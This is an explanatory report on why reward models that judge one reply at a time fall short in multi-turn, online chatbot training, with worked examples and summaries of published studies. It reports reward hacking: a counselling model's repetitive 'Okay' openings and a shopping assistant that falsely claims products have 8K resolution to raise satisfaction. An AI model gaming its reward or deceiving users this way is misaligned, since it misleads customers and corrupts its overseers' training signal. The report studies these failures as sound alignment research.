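# Why reward models that judge one reply at a time fall short for multi-turn, online alignment

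## What do pairwise reward models and pointwise classifiers learn?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text and returns a score. Chatbot developers use reward models because they can collect only a limited number of human judgements. People judge thousands of replies, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models judge one reply at a time. A pairwise reward model learns from choices between two texts, usually two replies to the same message, while a pointwise classifier learns from labels, such as good or bad, on single replies. Researchers in several lines of work argue that these models miss much of what makes a long conversation go well, and that they become outdated as the chatbot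 keeps training. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what the scores mean.

### From pretraining to a learned reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. After this pretraining it can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work has varied. The OpenAI team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model generated replies to 31,000 prompts, and the team trained it to raise the reward model's score. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting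 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

Training recipes have since grown, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer automatically instead of asking a reward model. They can't do this for ordinary advice and conversation, so they still use a learned reward for those.

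In one example conversation, a user tells an assistant they plan to bake their first sourdough loaf with a week-old starter, and the assistant wishes them luck. Later the user says the loaf came out flat and asks what went wrong. One possible reply (the list) gives eight common causes, with a remedy for each. Another (the question) asks only whether the dough had risen before it went into the oven.

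An exchange, or round, is one user message and the model's reply to it. The history, x, is everything said before the reply being judged, so here x contains the first exchange and the complaint about the loaf. A reply is written y. The policy, π, is the language model being trained, and it assigns each history a probability distribution over replies, π(y | x).

### Scores from comparisons

A labeller reads x and both replies and picks one. To turn such picks into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It gives every reply a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between scores:

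P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In practice r is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training loss on a comparison in which y won and y′ lost is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Suppose the reward model scores the list at 2.0 and the question at 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 in 100 labellers would pick the list. The loss is about 0.20 if the labeller picks the list and about 1.70 if they pick the question. The gradient on the score difference has size 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so picking the question leads to a larger correction. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted odds fit the labellers' choices.

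Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The added amount can even be different for every history. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and note that equivalent functions predict exactly the same preferences. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own. The list may be an excellent reply or only the better of two bad ones, and comparing more replies to the same message can't show which. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt, but this doesn't show whether any of the replies are good.

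The formula also rests on an assumption about annotators, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Under this assumption, every reply has one true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. If one annotator likes thorough lists and another prefers a quick question, their judgments are treated as noisy readings of the same utility.

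### Scores from labels on single replies

A pointwise classifier needs no second reply. Each training example consists of a history, one reply and a label z, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The model computes a score s(x, y), turns it into a probability p = σ(s(x, y)), and trains on the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

The labels can come from many sources. Chatbot users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes how such data from ChatGPT became an additional reward signal in an April 2025 model update. Reviewers mark replies as safe or unsafe. Answers to math problems can be labeled correct or incorrect. Lambert lists models that learn from these correctness labels separately, as outcome reward models, partly because they usually make a prediction at every token of the answer.

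If the classifier gives the list a score of 2.0, it predicts an 88% chance of a thumbs up. The loss is then 0.13 for a thumbs up and 2.13 for a thumbs down. Adding 10 to the score raises the predicted chance to 99.999% and the loss for a thumbs down to 12. A score of zero always means even odds for a classifier, so it can mark both replies as bad, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot do.

A drawback of the fixed zero is that the label also reflects influences on the user besides the reply. Someone annoyed about a ruined loaf may press thumbs down on any reply. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no labels. It models a rating as the sum of a part that depends on the reply and a nuisance term that depends only on the prompt. Fitting the differences between ratings of replies to the same prompt cancels the nuisance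 term. Fitting the ratings directly does not, but it can make better use of absolute information when informative comparisons are rare.

In their simulation without any nuisance term, direct fitting led to better choices in every instance, but the advantage shifted to fitting differences as the term grew. They also tested both approaches on a small Llama model's replies to 800 training prompts, rated by existing reward models. Fitting differences did clearly better once each prompt had 64 or more rated replies. With 512, it cut the shortfall from the best available choice by 9.7% to 24.0%, depending on which reward model rated the replies. Those are unusually many replies per prompt, since labellers for the original OpenAI recipe ranked between four and nine.

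Sun and colleagues asked whether reward modeling needs the Bradley-Terry loss at all. Their alternative ignores the pairing, labels every chosen reply 1 and every rejected reply 0, and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual replies. The classifier's raw score is then used as the reward. They reason that a reward model used to pick the best of several replies only has to rank them correctly, so its predicted probabilities don't need to be accurate.

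They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the data, with error rates controlled at 5% to 38%. Each newly trained judge then chose the best of 500 replies, and the existing reward model scored the choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The authors consider the whole range of error rates realistic for human annotators, so the result is a fair argument for trying classifiers.

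The experiment is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than it may look, because both kinds of judge learned from the same comparisons. It tests two losses, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback is worth collecting. Comparisons between replies to different prompts also produced better reward models than the usual comparisons between replies to the same prompt, especially when the two replies to a single prompt were very similar.

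*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in production, uses "pointwise" and "pairwise" differently from this report. It calls a Bradley-Terry model "pointwise" because the model scores each reply alone, and it calls a model "pairwise" if it takes both replies as input and predicts which is better. Both models learn from choices between replies, so both are pairwise reward models in the sense defined above. The system trains its chatbot on the Bradley-Terry model's scores and uses both models together for evaluation, to guard against replies that merely exploit one of them.

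### Judges that write a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. It can be pairwise, explaining which of two replies is better, or pointwise, writing a critique of a single reply and then a score. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that the pairwise kind requires many more judgements. Comparing every pair among 16 candidate replies takes 120 judgements, while scoring them singly takes 16.

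Their own method uses comparison data to train the kind of judge that needs less compute. The judge writes several critiques and scores for the preferred reply and several for the rejected one. Each attempt's reward depends on how often its score, compared with the scores for the other reply, ranks the preferred reply higher. It is less clear whether the written reasoning improves the judge. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks, while Song and colleagues cite work in which generative models beat Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data.

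### The training objective

Once there is a reward model, the policy trains to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation is over histories x from a dataset and replies y sampled from the policy. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model π₀, normally the policy before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's replies, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy can move to text unlike the reward model's training data, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls (over-optimisation).

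The best policy under this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose that the list and the question are the only possible replies and that the reference model writes each half the time. If their scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the best policy writes the list 82% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 0.5, and 57% with β = 5. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies both exponential terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the policy doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues show this in the second half of their result on equivalent rewards.

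Doubling both scores, however, has the same effect as halving β, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter here as well as their order. Sun and colleagues' argument relies only on order, so it applies to picking the best of 500 replies but not to training under this objective.

Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

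### One decision or many, old data or new

In the objective above, x comes from a dataset. The policy writes one reply, gets one score, and moves on to an unrelated x. In reinforcement learning, this is called a contextual bandit, a problem where each episode has one situation, one decision, and one reward. Ouyang and colleagues use the term for their setup, in which the episode ends after a single response. In the bread conversation, training stops at the question, before anyone answers it.

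A Markov decision process is the general case, in which decisions change what comes next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. The aim is to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

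Their application is writing a single text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token, so everything is predictable except the reward, which developers have to infer from human data. The process ends when the reply ends. In a conversation, the state is the history, the action is a whole reply, and the transition includes the user's next message, which nobody can compute in advance.

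The constant f(x) is harmless in a bandit because the policy has no influence over which x it gets, so its replies can't change the bonus. In a conversation, x is the history so far, which the policy's earlier replies help determine, so the policy is rewarded for steering towards histories with a higher f(x).

Training can also be offline or online, depending on where the data come from. Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand, as DPO does in its original form. In online training, the current policy generates new text and receives fresh feedback on it during training. Ordinary RLHF falls between the two: the policy writes new replies at every step, but a frozen reward model trained on an earlier policy's replies scores them. Many authors call this online, which is accurate for the text. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the cycle with comparisons on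 the latest policy, though most of their own comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

A 2011 result on imitation learning, which Sun and van der Schaar reproduce, shows how much fresh data can help. If a learner copies an expert from fixed recordings with an error rate of ε per step, the bound on its total mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε, because one mistake leads to situations that the recordings never covered. If the expert also labels the situations the learner reaches, the bound grows only with Tε. The two terms are equal for a single step, but for twenty steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 4 mistakes and Tε is 0.2.

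## In what sense do these models capture only one round of a conversation?

In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores one reply and the training episode ends there. The complaint that such a model captures only one round of a conversation can mean any of four things:

- The model can't see the earlier part of the conversation.
- Its labels compare or grade only the last reply.
- Its score measures the immediate quality of a reply and leaves out its value, meaning the expected quality of the rest of the conversation after it.
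- Another policy wrote the histories in its training data.

Most current reward models see the earlier conversation, and most learn only from labels on the last reply. It is harder to tell whether their scores leave out the reply's consequences, because that depends on what the raters were considering when they chose.

### Scoring each exchange alone

A judge that scored each exchange separately would have a limit that no amount of data could remove. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and then a cake recipe, and the assistant can give the quantities in grams (A) or cups (B). The user accepts either unit but wants the same one throughout, so (A, A) and (B, B) are good conversations, while (A, B) and (B, A) are bad ones. The user's two messages are the same in every case. The judge gives a reply in grams the score g(A) and a reply in cups the score g(B), and a conversation's score is the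 sum of its two reply scores.

For (A, A) to beat (A, B): g(A) + g(A) > g(A) + g(B), so g(A) > g(B)

For (B, B) to beat (B, A): g(B) + g(B) > g(B) + g(A), so g(B) > g(A)

No scores can satisfy both comparisons. Using a different scoring rule for each exchange doesn't help, because the same two comparisons then place contradictory requirements on the rule for the second exchange. Averaging the scores, or giving later ones less weight, leads to the same contradiction. Together, the two consistent conversations contain exactly the same exchanges as the two inconsistent ones, so the totals for the two pairs must be equal.

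The proof depends on adding the scores. If g(A) is 1 and g(B) is −1, multiplying them gives 1 for both consistent conversations and −1 for both inconsistent ones. But reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, so the additive case is the relevant one.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a more general result of this kind. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. In their example, an agent moves on a grid, its state is its position, and its task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies satisfy this task (always left, always right, always up and always down), but no Markov reward can make those four strictly better than all others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that such a reward determines a set of best actions for each state, so a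 policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must be optimal too. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, so is going left in some squares and up in others.

For a chatbot, the obstacle disappears once the state includes the whole history. A judge can score the first recipe 0, then score the second 1 if its units match the first's and 0 if they don't. Both consistent conversations then total 1, and both inconsistent ones total 0. Labellers can teach the judge this without rating whole conversations, because they will pick grams for the next recipe if the history uses grams, and cups if it uses cups. The same applies to safety, where each exchange can look harmless even though the conversation as a whole is not.

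Reward models for chat usually score each reply given the conversation up to that point, as in the counselling system that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. So the strict proof rules out very few systems in use. It is still useful because it shows what goes wrong if a developer shortens the input to save computation, or grades the exchanges in a log one by one.

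### Seeing the history and using it

A reward model can take the history as input and still use it poorly. Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable to learn, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. Language models handle long inputs much better than that argument would suggest, but how well a reward model uses them is an empirical question.

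In the sourdough conversation, the user mentioned a week-old starter in the first exchange and later complained that the loaf came out flat. A reply that blames the young starter looks well founded to someone who has read that exchange, but like a lucky guess to someone who has seen only the complaint. The best available evidence on such cases comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper borrows a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Most choices between replies are not basic in this sense. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

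The team built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which the context alone determines which reply is better. The examples come in pairs that share a prompt and two replies but have different contexts, which reverses the preference. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza business. The first is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second is better if it is for a business competition.

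Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as the design guarantees. With a one-sentence criterion, the reward model UltraRM matched the intended preference 88% of the time, and with a description of the user's situation, 77%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90% and 75%. People who checked a sample of 100 examples agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time, so the models missed differences that people could see. Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller reward model on the training portion of the dataset. Its accuracy rose from 87% to 98% with criteria and from 75% to 96% with situations, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from the training data rather than from a limit on what a reward model can represent.

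They also tried instructions that should have overridden the models' habits. In one test, they told the judge that the replies should be nonsense and to rate them at random. A judge that followed this would match the original human choices half the time, but UltraRM still matched them 72% of the time on real chatbot conversations. It did the same when told to rate bad replies higher. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instructions much better, matching the human choices 50% of the time in the first test and 39% in the second.

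The models date from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the main dataset, and the prompts are single messages with the context added, so the figures don't measure how well a current reward model follows a twenty-message conversation. I read them mainly as a warning that an input can be available to a model but have little effect on its score.

### What a reply leads to

Even a judge that uses the history perfectly sees only what came before the reply. In standard data collection, labellers read a conversation and rank options for the assistant's next message without seeing what follows. *MUSIC* (2025) likewise describes standard preference datasets as typically contrasting only the final turn. These labels can still reflect how a reply fits the conversation so far, as the recipe example shows.

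This matters most obviously for clarifying questions. Suppose the assistant can either guess that the starter was too young or ask whether the dough had risen before it went into the oven. A rater gives the guess 0.6, since it is at least an answer, and the question 0.3. Now suppose that the guess is right 60% of the time, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.2. Asking takes some of the user's time, which subtracts 0.1, but the assistant's next message is then right 95% of the time.

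Value of guessing: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.68

Value of asking: −0.1 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.86

The rater scores the guess higher, but the question has the higher value if the policy makes good use of the user's answer. If the policy gets the diagnosis right only half the time after asking, the value of asking falls to −0.1 + 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.50, and guessing is better.

| Reply | Rater's score | Value if the policy uses the answer well 95% of the time | Value if it does so 50% of the time |
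| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Question | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The break-even point is 72.5%. The value of asking also depends on the user. If a quarter of users leave when the assistant asks them something, and an abandoned conversation is worth nothing, even the 95% policy gets only 0.62 from asking. So the question has no correct label until someone specifies who will continue the conversation and how.

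In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request because of ordinary labelling. Annotators who see only the next message may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. The researchers instead continue the conversation before labelling. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, a language model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer is the one the user wanted. They repeat this for several simulated users with different readings of the same request. If asking and answering directly do equally well, they prefer the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

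They tested this on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with three base models of seven or eight billion parameters. Training on the new labels, which look just one exchange ahead, raised F1 by 4 to 5% compared with standard labels. F1 combines the share of wanted answers a system gives with the share of its answers that are right. The models also became about 3% more accurate at deciding whether they needed to ask a question. These gains are modest and the setting is narrow. Because the users were simulated, the test can't measure how much human raters undervalue questions.

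In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) go further and object to treating each turn as a separate problem and collecting a preference between two replies at every turn. They argue that a rater can tell whether the assistant reached its objective only from the full conversation. They add that labels on intermediate replies could introduce harmful biases, because later replies can change how good an earlier one was. In one of their examples, a seller's overly high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but may turn out to be a good move in a longer negotiation.

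Clarifying questions are their other example. A rater choosing between an answer and a question would need to know how the user will respond and how that response will change the chatbot's next message. Shani and colleagues think this is very hard to judge in advance, so they ask for one preference between two complete conversations that began the same way. Their experiments support training on such preferences, but the argument depends on raters being poor at predicting conversations, not on the experimental results.

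### Value labels go out of date

A drawback of judging replies by their value is that the values change when the policy does, while the rater's scores of 0.6 and 0.3 stay the same because they describe the replies as they stand. Suppose a developer collects value labels while the policy uses users' answers well only half the time. Those labels correctly rate guessing higher than asking. If the developer then improves the policy so that it uses answers well more than 72.5% of the time, asking becomes the better choice, but training on the old labels still pushes the policy to guess. The policy may also ask so few questions that it gets little practice at using the answers.

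*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju et al., 2025) describes the same problem in general reinforcement learning. In its example, an agent can move to one of two states. A weak policy does better from the second state, where it collects 10, while the best policy collects 20 from the first. The two policies' results therefore produce opposite preferences. If the dataset doesn't record which policy produced which result, a learner that assumes they all came from the best policy will attribute the contradiction to chance in the environment and misjudge what each action leads to.

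Their solution is to tag each piece of data with the policy that produced it. They tested this on simulated robot control, not on chatbots, but the idea would carry over easily enough because a developer usually knows which version of a model wrote a conversation. Zhang and colleagues' labels, for instance, depend on what one particular answering model could do with a clarification, so a much better or worse model would have needed different labels.

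### Histories that the policy didn't write

The last sense of "one round" is about where the conversation histories come from. In a history taken from a dataset, someone else or an older model wrote the earlier assistant messages, but when people use the finished chatbot, it has written all of them itself, including any mistakes and bad habits.

A reward model that judges each reply after a history taken from a dataset can miss repetition. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model, one reply at a time, on conversations from a private dataset, and the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One reply that starts with "Okay" is fine, so a judge that sees only the dataset history has no reason to mark it down, but a patient who hears it again and again would notice. To penalise the repetition, a reward model needs to see histories that contain the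 policy's own earlier replies.

They then had the policy hold its own conversations with another language model that played the patient. The policy wrote up to four replies per conversation. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average score. The reward-model score kept rising, but performance on a benchmark of mental health conversations improved at first and then declined, much as it had when training on single replies. Some of the same habits also appeared, such as asking several questions at once.

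The experiment changed whose conversation histories the reward model was given, but the reward model was still the one trained on psychologists' preferences between individual replies. So it is good evidence that putting the policy in its own conversations isn't enough. It doesn't show how much of the remaining problem comes from reply-level labels, since a policy can also exploit a reward model's errors in a single exchange.

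### Do raters already judge by consequences?

Shani and colleagues assume that a rater can't tell where a reply will lead. I think the best objection to the whole argument is that raters may often be able to tell. If they can, and they take it into account, a label on a single reply may already contain much of what seems to be missing. For example, someone who has used chatbots for years may pick the question about the dough because they expect a better answer afterwards.

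In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average. For a reply y to a history x,

A(x, y) = Q(x, y) − V(x)

Here Q(x, y) is the value of the reply, including any immediate penalty, and V(x) is the average of Q over the replies the policy might write. If the 95% policy asks and guesses equally often, V is 0.77, so the question has an advantage of 0.09 and the guess −0.09. Since V depends only on the history, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, as the constant f(x) does. So we can't tell from comparisons between replies to the same history whether a learned score is closer to Q or to the advantage. In either case, the gap of 0.18 between the question and the guess includes their later consequences.

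Some evidence suggests that people give feedback of this sort. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Some participants first saw the dog behave badly, some saw it take a safe but slow route, and some saw it take the best route. In the final episode, the dog always took the safe, slow route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had seen bad behaviour gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8, those who had seen the slow route gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. They were evidently judging the step against what they had come to expect from the dog.

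*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. The usual account is that they prefer the one with the larger sum of immediate rewards. The alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. For example, one car might be speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the better immediate rewards because nothing bad has happened to it so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

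The team collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed rewards did. Reward functions learned by assuming that preferences follow regret also led to policies that served people's goals better. They note that their model assumes people can recognise good and bad decisions, which is less likely where people have little expertise. This matters for chatbots because a rater has to predict what another person will say, whereas each move in the grid world had a predictable result.

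*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to chatbots. Systems such as ChatGPT hold long conversations, but developers trained them one reply at a time, as if nothing after the reply mattered. Nobody had explained this choice, which is strange if the reward model measures immediate quality. It makes sense if raters judge by regret, because the reward model then learns an advantage, which already accounts for what happens later in the conversation.

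They measure advantage against the best possible policy instead of the policy's average. The best reply to any history then gets 0, and every worse reply gets a negative number. If the 95% policy is the best possible, the question gets 0 and the guess gets −0.18. A policy that picks the highest-scoring reply to each history, without accounting for later exchanges, will behave as well as possible over the whole conversation. Maximizing the sum of the scores leads to the same behavior, because the best total still available from any history is 0.

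Reply-level labels can be enough for a multi-turn task under fairly demanding conditions. Raters have to consider a reply's consequences and predict them well, including what this particular policy will do next. The training data also have to cover the sort of history that the policy will reach. In Knox and colleagues' account, however, raters judge against ideal decisions. Such a rater would favour asking about the dough even when the actual policy would waste the answer. With the 50% policy, asking lowers the value from 0.68 to 0.50.

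A developer who tries to fix a one-round reward model by adding up its scores over a conversation can make things worse. Learned scores still contain the arbitrary constant f(x), so the best reply won't get exactly 0 at every history. If the scores tend to be positive, the policy can gain by keeping the conversation going. Knox and colleagues found a version of this in small grid worlds, where they compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that picked the best immediate one. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the scores rewarded going round in circles and whether the task called for stopping.

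Pointwise labels can also shift with people's expectations. Participants in the dog experiment rated the same action lower once they had grown used to better behaviour, and users who have come to expect more from a chatbot may likewise start to mark down replies they once liked. Like the annoyance over a ruined loaf, this shift cancels in comparisons but not in a thumbs up or thumbs down. However, when the policy gets better at continuing the conversation, Q itself changes, which affects comparisons too.

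Developers can influence what raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards either summed rewards or regret. Showing people the relevant quantities worked well, as did training them to apply one of the standards. Changing just the wording of the question had significant effects only in some settings. In a follow-up with a new task, trained people no longer conformed to one of the standards, possibly because the work was too tiring. These were again sequential decision tasks, not chats. Still, the results suggest that asking "which reply is better?" and "which reply will lead to a better conversation?" may well produce different data, so developers who want advantage-like labels should probably ask for them.

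None of this helps if the reply itself distorts the rater's prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants that know the features of three products while the customer does not. The customer's utility is −1 for a purchase that fails their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. They used a large language model to play the customers and rate the assistant. When it gave the ratings straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while the customers' true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did.

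The customers here were judging by consequences, because they were happy when they expected a good purchase, and the assistant had learned to create that expectation. To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and showed the rater how it turned out before asking for a rating. Utility then rose during training along with satisfaction, and the assistants trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. Waiting until the end of the conversation to ask for a rating wouldn't have been enough, because the customers only discovered what they had bought after it was over.

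## Does the fault lie in the training data or in the kind of model?

A reward model can read the whole history and still judge conversations badly if its training examples rarely depend on anything but the last reply. In that case, developers could keep the same kind of model and change what they compare. They would need a different kind of model only if learning from comparisons were the problem. Measurements so far mostly suggest that the data is at fault, though in several cases extra data of almost any kind might also have helped.

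### What the datasets contain

According to *MUSIC*, widely used preference datasets consist mainly of two kinds of pair. Most pairs contain a single exchange, and the rest are longer conversations that are identical up to the final reply. One such dataset is Skywork, which developers have used to train several leading reward models. Both kinds of pair are easy to collect, because a labeller reads only one history and two replies. Comparing two long conversations takes much more work, since they may differ slightly at many points.

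If the two replies in every training pair share a history, training can't teach a reward model which histories are better. Suppose a model scores a conversation by adding a score for the last reply to a score for the history. It gives a careful conversation 1.0 for the reply and 0 for the history, and a careless one 0.8 and 0.5, so the careless conversation scores higher, 1.3 to 1.0. In a pair with a shared history, the 0.5 appears on both sides and cancels, like the constant f(x) earlier, so training on such pairs can't correct it. If a labeller instead compares the two whole conversations and picks the careful one, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(1.0 − 1.3), or about 0.85, and training lowers the 0.5.

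In practice, a reward model's scores for histories won't be random, because it starts from a pretrained language model that already represents a good deal about conversation. But the preference data contains nothing that shows whether those scores are right.

### Conversations that go wrong at every exchange

*MUSIC* adds the missing comparisons without human labellers. It takes a conversation from the existing dataset and cuts it off after a randomly chosen exchange. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues it twice, playing both the user and the assistant, for up to five more exchanges.

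In the preferred version, the assistant answers each message. In the rejected version, it invents a request that is similar to the user's but different, then writes a good answer to that one. Only the answer goes into the transcript. If the user asks why their sourdough came out flat, for example, the assistant might give excellent instructions for making flatbread. The simulated user responds to what the assistant wrote, so the two conversations diverge.

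This produced about 31,000 pairs, which the researchers added to about 73,000 from the Skywork dataset. They trained one reward model on the Skywork pairs alone and another on the combined set. Both started from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and were trained with the Bradley-Terry loss for the same number of steps.

To test them, the researchers used each reward model to choose a chatbot's replies over three exchanges. The chatbot wrote two, four or eight candidate replies to each message, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a simulated user answered it. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, seeing each pair in both orders. It consistently preferred the conversations guided by the reward model with the added data, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. One would expect this from a better reward model, since its choices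 matter more when there are more candidates.

The added data didn't make the model worse at judging single replies either. On RewardBench, a test of mainly single exchanges, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

Since the loss stayed the same, the Bradley-Terry formula can't have held the first reward model back. The formula takes two scores and a choice, and it works equally well whether the scores are for replies or whole conversations. So the result is good evidence that pairwise learning isn't inherently limited to one round.

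The result is weaker evidence that comparisons across several exchanges caused the improvement. The second model had 31,000 more pairs to learn from, and there was no control with the same number of extra ordinary pairs. The improvement on single-prompt reasoning suggests that some of the benefit was general. Each bad reply also answers the wrong question, so a judge could often catch it by reading that one exchange. A judge that learned to do this well might still miss an inconsistency between exchanges, such as a cake recipe in cups after a bread recipe in grams.

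Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the added training data, simulated the user in the test and picked the winners, so the second reward model may have learned some of Gemini's preferences along with what makes a conversation good.

### Keeping ordinary pairs and adding the history

A developer can also keep comparing single replies but show the reward model the conversation before them. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes this approach for a small language model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin. The team first trained the language model with a reward model that scored each reply alone, then with one that compared its reply with a reference answer and rewarded it if its reply won. For multi-turn conversations, the team gave the second reward model the full history.

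The score on MultiChallenge, a 2025 benchmark of hard tasks within long conversations, rose from 44.4 before either stage to 47.7 after the first and 55.1 after the second. The training comparisons came from pairing a strong model's replies with a weak model's and filtering the results with a checklist, so nobody had to label whole conversations.

The Nanbeige team credits the last gain to using context from earlier exchanges. However, the report gives no result for the same training without that context, and the second stage also brought new data and a different reward. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult single prompts, rose by almost as much in that stage, from 66.6 to 73.8. A generally better model would produce both gains. Still, the jump on MultiChallenge suggests that a pairwise reward model can help in a long conversation.

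### The same request with and without a history

Chatbots learn from the same kind of data as reward models, so they may have the same weakness. To isolate this weakness, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) places related exchanges before requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of single prompts. Each conversation has up to eight user messages. Every request makes sense by itself, so the model doesn't need the history to answer the last one. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so the tested model doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

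GPT-4.1, acting as judge, compared each model's reply after the history with its reply to the request alone. If the history made no difference, each would win about half the time. For nine of the ten models, the reply after the history won less than half the time. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. A model can in principle exceed 50% by drawing on earlier exchanges, but Graf and colleagues don't establish why Qwen 3 8B did so when the larger Qwen model didn't.

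The last two columns of this table show how often each model's replies beat a fixed GPT-4 answer to the single prompt.

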